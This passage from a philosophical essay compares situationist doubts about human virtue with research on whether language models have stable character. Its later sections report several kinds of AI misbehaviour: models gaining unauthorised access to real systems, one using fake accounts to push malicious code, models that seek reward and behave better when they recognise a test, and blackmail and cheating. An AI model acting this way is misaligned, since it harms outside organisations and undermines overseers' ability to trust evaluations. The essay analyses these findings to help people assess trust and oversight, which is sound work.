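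She would do no better by asking the trustee about himself. Sun and Schwitzgebel describe a 2014 study in which prisoners rated themselves as kinder, more honest and more trustworthy than the average member of the community. They also rated themselves above average on every other good quality they were asked about, except obeying the law.

Westra could accept much of this, because he thinks ordinary people mean something less demanding by "compassionate" than philosophers do. We judge whether people are compassionate by watching how they treat their family, friends and colleagues, while most experiments on helping involve strangers. People spend about 60 per cent of their social time with 15 others, so it makes sense to care most about how someone behaves within that group. A man who drives his friends to the airport and comforts them when they are sad may be compassionate in the ordinary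 sense, even if he walks past a stranger's dropped papers.

This is a good defence of what we usually say about our friends. But Westra concedes that we are probably less reliable at judging how far someone's compassion extends beyond their own circle, which is what the mother needs to know. She may be right that the trustee has always been kind and honest with her, but after her death he will be dealing with a boy he hardly knows.

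### Relying on people without certifying their virtue

People rely on one another every day without first finding out who belongs to a virtuous minority. The mother could do the same by asking the trustee for a solemn promise, choosing someone with a reputation to lose, appointing a professional or giving him little chance to steal.

If the trustee is himself a situationist, he may not be able to promise sincerely. Cohon (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes working with Jason D'Cruz on whether someone who thinks people lack cross-situational consistency can do so. In *Promises and Consistency* (2017), they argue that such a person cannot promise in good faith. The difficulty is clearest when a vow covers many years. The trustee would be assuring the mother that he will protect the fund whatever happens, while believing that his actions will depend on circumstances neither of them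 can foresee.

The trustee might promise only to try. *Promising to Try* gives the example of an Olympic luger whose young daughter begs her to promise a gold medal. The luger is determined to do her best but knows that effort alone cannot guarantee a win. Someone who promises to try signals that a backup plan would be wise. The trustee could also make a narrower promise that he can keep at once, such as to give up sole access to the account this week, before any temptation arises.

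D'Cruz (2015), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Moral Consequence of Consistency*, objects that backup plans are incompatible with trust. In his example, Ingrid asks Seth to promise not to eat the macaroons she is saving for her dinner guests. If she buys ice cream on the way home in case he eats them, she does not trust him. D'Cruz thinks a consistent situationist would always have to hedge like this, and could rely on other people but never trust them. They would also have to give up much ordinary gratitude and resentment.

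This would be a real loss between friends, but it matters less for a trust fund. The mother can require a second signature because every well-run trust has one, without suggesting that she suspects this man. She may also care more about her son's money than about whether her attitude counts as trust. But D'Cruz is right that precautions have limits. Parents can choose a nursery with inspectors and install a camera, but they still have to trust whoever looks after the child.

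Reputations and roles support good conduct differently, by surrounding people with others who expect it. In *Virtue Ethics and Situationist Personality Psychology*, Merritt (2000) thinks we should choose our social settings with these expectations in mind. Alfano uses the term "factitious virtue" for conduct that simulates virtue with the help of such influences. Roles also make people easier to judge. As Sun and Schwitzgebel note, an employer usually wants to know whether someone will be compassionate towards patients or colleagues, which is easier to find out than whether the person is good overall.

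Promises, reputation and audits all still depend on character to some degree. A promise restrains only people disposed to keep promises, a reputation only those who care what others think, and an audit only those who fear exposure. These are lasting dispositions, but they are common and need not be virtues. Some may be local traits, and Vranas himself suggests that we may judge people within a limited range of situations. The mother can therefore rely on dispositions that most candidates have, rather than search for a rare one that she may not recognise.

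She can also have ordinary people check one another. If each of two signatories would agree to an improper withdrawal 10 per cent of the time, and their decisions are independent, both will agree only 1 per cent of the time. If they are partners in the same failing firm, both may be tempted at once, and the figure could be close to 10 per cent. So she should choose two people with separate finances and no loyalty to each other. She can find out whether they meet these conditions without knowing whether either is virtuous.

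A second signature protects the money better than it protects the boy's interests. If he asks for half the fund at nineteen to start a business, two careful and law-abiding signatories might refuse because it is less trouble, or agree to stop him asking. The mother has to hope that at least one of them will care enough about him to think it through.

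## Whether character predicts what language models do

A trustee can now give much of the routine work to an AI model, and the model's developer may vouch for its honesty as a friend would vouch for a person's. Most such systems are language models, which learn to continue a text. In pre-training, developers have the model predict the next word across a huge amount of human writing, and it learns to imitate all sorts of people, honest and dishonest. In post-training, they use example conversations, ratings and automatic graders to reinforce the answers they want. The model ends up with a characteristic manner, and may be polite, for example, and unwilling to help plan a burglary.

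Some developers want that manner to amount to something like good character. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values the company wants its general-access Claude models to have. It relies largely on explaining those values, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the document in training to produce practice material and rank the model's answers.

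The approach fits McDowell's view that nobody could write down what a virtuous person knows as a set of rules. But Anthropic also wants Claude to generally put safety, including not undermining human oversight, ahead of ethics when they conflict, because training may have left it with flawed values. The mother wanted a second signature for a similar reason.

### Irrelevant stories and moral choices

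Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, borrowed the situationists' method. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images that had no bearing on any moral question. A third of each were pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant, so a text might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. After one of these, a model had to choose between two actions, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run and ignoring them. Shaw and colleagues calculated how likely it was to choose the action that kept a moral rule:

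P(keeps the rule) / (P(keeps the rule) + P(breaks the rule))

In Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, unpleasant texts lowered this probability by over 30 per cent on average, even when the right choice was obvious. But pleasant and neutral texts also lowered it in that model. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered it by at most a little over 10 per cent in any model. Most of Llama's drop therefore seems to come from putting any irrelevant story before the question, which looks more like confusion than a bad mood. Shaw and colleagues tried the images on only two small models, where the effects were around 1 per cent.

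GPT-4.1, the one large commercial model in the study, was much steadier. Unpleasant texts significantly changed its choices in the clear-cut cases but not in hard dilemmas. They also did not significantly change its judgements of other people's conduct in two other sets of questions.

The models also had to answer "A" or "B" immediately, so they were tested only under something like the time pressure on the late seminary students. Letting them reason first reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Telling them to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help, and it made two of the small models more sensitive to them. The leading models of late 2026 are far larger and usually reason before acting, so the 30 per cent figure is not an estimate of their behaviour.

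Small models can also contradict themselves when only the framing of a question changes. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum 2026) reports a test in which three small models answered several questions about the same situation, within one ethical theory at a time, and their answers were translated into formal logic. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78 per cent, depending on the theory and the situation. Some of these contradictions may be defensible, because the questions stressed slightly different considerations, but a rate of 78 per cent is hard to explain that way.

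### Steady in one role, different in the next

Larger models can be extremely stable. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models play 100 different characters and answer 30 moral questions in each role, on a scale from 0 to 5. They asked every question ten times. Their measure of "robustness" is the inverse of how much a model's answers varied within a role:

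robustness = 1 / average standard deviation of repeated answers

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 108 for robustness, so its answers typically varied by about a hundredth of a point. The least robust models scored about 3.3, so their answers varied by about 0.3 points. Model family, such as Claude, GPT or Llama, accounted for 96 per cent of the differences in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and model size made no clear difference. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness depends mainly on post-training, where developers differ most.

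They also measured how much the answers changed from one role to another. The most changeable model varied only 1.6 times as much as the least changeable, with no clear pattern by model family. Models that were steadier within a role were no less changeable between roles (the correlation was −0.03). So a model can have near-perfect stability within a role while its answers depend heavily on which role it is playing.

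This is weaker evidence against global traits than it may appear. A model told to play a villain should give a villain's answers, as an actor would, because that is what the researchers asked for. It would be more worrying if a model that had agreed to play a ruthless banker then took real money from a client's account, but a questionnaire cannot show whether it would.

The software around a model also matters. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBench*, gave personality questionnaires to four models before and after describing a context, such as being in a bar or losing a job. The models had stable starting profiles, and their scores mostly shifted modestly. Where GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score fell, it typically fell by about 2 points on a scale that runs to 60. When the same model ran inside AutoGen, a framework that turns a model into an agent, the score fell by nearly 20 points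 in several locations. A firm that buys an accounting agent therefore cannot assume that it will behave like the model inside it.

Nearly all of these results concern what models answer, which may be a poor guide to what they do. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) cites work by Han and colleagues (2025) in which giving a model a persona changed how it described itself, but its behaviour in concrete situations matched that description only weakly. Shaw and colleagues cite other studies of a "value-action gap" between the values models state and those their choices imply. People's questionnaire scores at least predict their average behaviour moderately well. A test of whether a model keeps honest accounts should therefore have it do bookkeeping rather than answer questions about its honesty.

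### Narrow training with wide effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure computer code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is evidence that models have more than local traits, because if they had only local traits, teaching them one bad habit should change little else.

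One explanation is the persona selection model, which holds that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training mostly brings out and refines one of them. Training on insecure code might then make the model act like the kind of person who would write such code, and who would also behave badly in other contexts. Situationists doubted that people's traits are this broad, but a model trained on many stories about honest and dishonest characters may have learned to be more consistent than the people who wrote them.

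Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested whether narrow training can also change conduct for the better. They started with Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, and trained it only to be helpful. In that state, more than 90 per cent of its responses to their safety tests were unsafe. They then wrote four constitutions:

- a consequentialist one, which judges acts by their results;
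- a deontological one, based on Kant's universal rules and respect for persons;
- a virtue-ethical one, based on Aristotle and on excellence in one's roles;
- a "subordinate" one, for an agent that accepts the goals and authority of humans.

To produce training examples, Del Pinal and colleagues began with a harmful request, such as whether it is better to rob a convenience store in the morning or at night. The helpful-only model answered it, and a much larger model then criticised and revised the answer using one constitution. The researchers paired the original request with the revised answer, which in this case was a refusal.

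Each final model learned from 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers. The other half covered many kinds of harm for the "broad" models, and only harassment or only illegal acts for the "narrow" ones. Del Pinal and colleagues removed examples that overlapped with a category reserved for testing. For instance, the harassment examples contained nothing about weapons, so a test on weapons would be new to the model trained on them.

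Training each narrow model on 500 examples of one kind of harm made it much safer, including in the categories missing from its training. The model that improved least gave unsafe responses about 56 percentage points less often than the helpful-only model, though at least a third of its responses were still unsafe.

The order in which the constitutions performed changed when the test moved further from the training.

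| Safety training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of harm | General safety | Virtue-ethical safest, consequentialist and deontological level, subordinate least safe |
| Harassment only | General safety | Consequentialist clearly safest |
| Many kinds of harm | Misinformation | Virtue-ethical, consequentialist and deontological level, subordinate least safe |
| Illegal acts only, without misinformation | Misinformation | Virtue-ethical and deontological safer than consequentialist |

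Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should also judge a constitution by its projectability, or how well its effects carry over to situations unlike those in training. Similarly, a mother who hires the trustee with the best record in quarterly accounts risks passing over a candidate who would do better in a crisis.

It is less clear that the training produced a global trait. Every safety test involved someone openly asking for something harmful, and the model usually only had to refuse. None of the models had to stay honest while a deadline approached or a supervisor pressed them to cheat. Doris could call this a local trait for refusing harmful requests, though a broad one, like people's willingness to lie in private for money.

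A further test makes it less likely that a general habit of refusing explains the results. Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they endorsed each of 360 statements typical of different ethical outlooks. Consequentialist training on one kind of harm made a model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about duty, while deontological training did the reverse. The results were less clear for the subordinate models, some of which hedged a lot. The test also revealed little about the effect of the virtue-ethical constitution, because the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics. This test, too, measured which statements a model endorsed, which may not reveal how it would act.

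### Controls inside a model

Researchers can also look for traits inside a model, which psychologists cannot easily do with a trustee. Zhang and colleagues studied a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They wrote pairs of reactions to the same situation, one high and one low in a personality trait such as conscientiousness. They then searched the model's internal activity for features, patterns that appeared often with one kind of reaction and rarely with the other. One feature was active for 347 of 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of 500 careless ones. When they reworded all the reactions, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature did not depend only on particular words.

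Zhang and colleagues then strengthened or weakened such features while the model gave advice about a separate, varied set of situations. For each of the five traits studied, the advice moved in the expected direction and still made sense. On tests of social skill, the same changes improved some of the model's abilities at the expense of others.

A single internal feature can thus influence behaviour in many situations, but it may not be equally active in all of them when nobody interferes. Predicting what the model will do also requires knowing what controls the feature's activity.

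In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) found signs that a trait's internal basis does vary with the situation. In two other models of about 8 billion parameters, the units associated with one trait differed considerably between topics of conversation. By one measure, the units for a single trait could differ as much between two topics as the units for two different traits did. But questions on the same topic produced similar activity, and related topics produced overlapping patterns. This resembles the if-then profiles that Mischel and Shoda described in children.

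The two studies are compatible, because a model could have some controls that work nearly everywhere and others that work only in certain conversations. Both studies concern small models and ordinary personality traits, so neither shows how consistently a leading model of late 2026 is honest across situations.

### Good character that developers can copy

Philosophers who think virtue is rare have to explain how anyone could find the few people who have it. But a developer that builds one honest model can run a million copies of it, so honesty among its models is as common as the developer chooses. The number of honest people hardly matters, except through what the model learned from them.

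Citing Lott's comparison of virtue to a difficult skill, Shaw and colleagues suggest that examples of people behaving well in adverse conditions may be scarce in the text that models learn from. A model that continues a story in the most likely way will then have the stressed character behave badly. One of their small models did reason about what somebody in a bad mood would probably do. If this is right, developers have to supply many of the missing examples themselves, because the model has not learned a virtuous character well enough for them to simply bring it out.

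Copying also changes how much evidence a tester can collect. The mother can see her trustee face a given quarter only once, and 60 honest accounts still leave room for a failure rate of nearly 5 per cent. A developer can restart the same model in the same situation a thousand times. If its failure rate there were 0.3 per cent, all thousand runs would go well only about one time in twenty:

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

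A clean record of that length therefore supports a much better prediction of average behaviour than any person's record could. But if the model then does the task a million times, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent still means 3,000 failures.

Copies of a model are also likely to fail together, because copying a good character copies its blind spots too. A second signature protects the fund only if the two signatories decide independently. If both are copies of one model, whatever deceives the first will probably deceive the second.

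### Vouching for a model in tested uses

Someone persuaded by Doris would certify a model for particular uses but refuse to call it honest in general. Shaw and colleagues recommend something close to this. They warn against assuming that good conduct on one task will carry over to others, and they advise developers to keep models out of situations where they are likely to behave badly, just as Doris advises people to avoid such situations themselves.

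In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic similarly distinguishes "pervasive" misalignment, which runs through a model's conduct, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in certain circumstances. The company argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped its notice. It claims only that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low, and it admits that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. In people, too, dishonesty that appears only in certain circumstances, such as when a trustee's firm is about to fail, is harder to rule out than thorough dishonesty.

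Webber's objection that there are too many local traits to learn is less of a problem for models. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, so testing each a thousand times takes about a million runs. For comparison, Costa and colleagues made 30,000 requests to each model for a single questionnaire. Twenty features would take over a billion runs, which is much harder but conceivable for a large company.

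It is harder to know which features to include. A tester might vary the deadline, the size of the reward and the tone of the instructions, but never think to give the model a way to contact strangers on the internet. The results may also no longer hold when the developer releases a new version. Anthropic itself lists the possibility that a model's tendencies will change suddenly as models grow. A use therefore counts as tested only if it was tested on the version in use, with the same software around it.

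### What the model thinks is happening

Sreenivasan complained that experimenters neglected how their subjects understood the situation. For AI models, this problem has already had consequences outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had configured the tests wrongly and the systems were real.

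A person who breaks into what he believes is a mock-up of a bank has not shown that he is a burglar. For the same reason, the incidents in which Claude entered organisations' systems are weaker evidence of bad character than the facts alone suggest. But Montmarquet's reply applies here too, since a careful person would look for signs that the bank was real. The excuse also made no practical difference to the organisations.

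Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no other case as serious as these four. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do comparable harm. A first automatic scan found only 9.2 million with signs of internet access that needed a closer look, and many of those will have been harmless too. The very low overall failure rate is therefore weak evidence about the rate in diagnostic situations.

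Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one such situation, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

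These were actions by a leading model, so they matter more for late 2026 than questionnaire answers from a model with 3 billion parameters. They also show how much a tester's chance of finding a problem depends on the number of runs. With a failure rate of 9 in 43, a single run would have had a 79 per cent chance of showing nothing wrong, and ten runs would still have missed the problem about one time in ten.

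Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. XenoSpectrum reports that the two possible explanations are better training and the models' awareness of being tested. Better training would justify more trust in the newer models. But if they behaved better because they knew they were being tested, the test no longer shows how they behave when they think the situation is real.

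A simple example shows how far this can distort a result. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in them, but behaves well only half the time when it does not think anyone is testing it. Its score on the tests will be:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

A developer would see good conduct in 95 per cent of tests, while users might see it 50 per cent of the time. More tests of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

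### Learning to please the grader

A model's good conduct can depend on being assessed even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. During training, an automatic grader scores the model's work, and the training reinforces whatever scores well. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically, though for different reasons.

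To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about the grader:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty.
3. They trained the other copy on documents that reversed these preferences.
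4. They gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The documents had to describe the grader and the leadership as having conflicting preferences. If they had mentioned only the grader, a model trying to serve its developers might have inferred that the developers wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the correct party each time.

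They then applied it to two snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, one from early and one from late in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted, and this dependence was about five times as strong as in the earlier snapshot. In one condition the late snapshot was honest 91 per cent of the time, which would have looked like good character to anyone who saw only that condition.

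This is close to the fair test that Alfano wanted for people, in which experimenters vary what someone believes and check whether the behaviour changes accordingly. They couldn't run it as cleanly on a trustee, because he can't be copied and may not believe the documents. One limit of the method is that the snapshots were not the o3 that OpenAI released. Another is that the documents themselves seem to have made honesty more prominent in the models' reasoning, so the difference between the two conditions is more informative than either percentage alone.

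Højmark and colleagues do not treat reward-seeking as a global trait. A model may reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation, because its coding training involved so many graders. They claim to have measured reward-seeking only for the kinds of task they tested, but it can spread across those. In their tests, a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on coding tests shifted its behaviour in the grader's favour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

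Models from 2026 show some evidence of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's own reasoning mentioned one. They also found that models could recognise tests for reward-seeking. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user. A model that sides with users because it expects to be graded on doing so is still seeking reward, even though it passes the test.

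### How much assurance an outside reviewer could give

Anthropic claimed in its risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because training had made them trustworthy or the safeguards were strong.

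A mother could have the same kind of confidence in a trustee who has never had the password to the account. His lack of access is a good reason not to worry for now, but it isn't evidence that he is honest, and it ends when he gets the password. Models are quickly becoming more capable, so this reason for confidence is weakening.

Jurkovic and colleagues were much less reassured about character itself. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

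Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although METR says that the company redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change. With fuller access, a reviewer might have been either more or less reassured.

Better access would not solve the whole problem because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for finding out whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Some uncertainty of this kind is acceptable when predicting a model's average behavior, but not for assurance, where what matters most is what the model would do in a rare situation where it could cause great harm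 and did not expect anyone to notice.

### Regularities without character

Some philosophers would reject the comparison between models and trustees altogether. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that language models have internal states that work somewhat like emotions. When researchers altered such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rates of blackmail, flattery and cheating on tasks changed. Zare denies that this amounts to character, which on the Aristotelian account requires three further things:

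- a body to regulate, so that things can go well or badly for the agent itself;
- continuity over time, so that its experiences add up to a history;
- an integrated view of itself, which ties that history to lasting values.

Constantinescu and Crisp argued in 2022 that robots cannot literally be virtuous because they lack right feeling, choice and practical wisdom. Shaw and colleagues caution that their results do not show that models have character traits in the way people do.

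This is a strong objection to praising or blaming a model as one would a person, but a weaker objection to predicting what it will do. The trustee who behaves well only because of the accountant's inspections is not honest by Aristotle's standard either, but the mother can predict his conduct accurately while the inspections continue. A well-tested regularity is enough to predict average behavior in familiar conditions, and often single acts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost exactly the same answer each time Costa and colleagues repeated a question in the same role, so one can forecast its next answer without deciding whether it has a self.

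A regularity in a model's past behaviour is not enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. The late o3 snapshot kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but an observer could not tell from those runs alone that the figure would fall to 13 per cent if that belief changed. To predict the fall, the observer would have to know what the good behaviour causally depends on. Researchers can investigate this by changing a model's beliefs or its internal features, without first settling whether it has a character.

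The answer resembles one part of Aristotle's account of virtue, the requirement that a virtuous person do the right thing for its own sake. This requirement affects how someone acts when the rewards change, as well as whether they deserve praise. A model that keeps accurate accounts because the boy needs them has a reason to continue after the grading stops, while a reward-seeker may not.

Zare would agree that good outputs are not enough, and proposes testing whether a model's dispositions stay stable when its incentives and circumstances change. Some of Zare's conditions could matter for such tests too, though not always in the way the objection suggests. A model that forgets each conversation cannot learn from its lapses or care about its reputation, but it also cannot grow resentful over fifteen years or gradually persuade itself to borrow from the fund. If developers give models lasting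 memories, each copy will acquire its own history, and a thousand tests of a fresh copy may no longer show how a copy with ten years of memories will behave.
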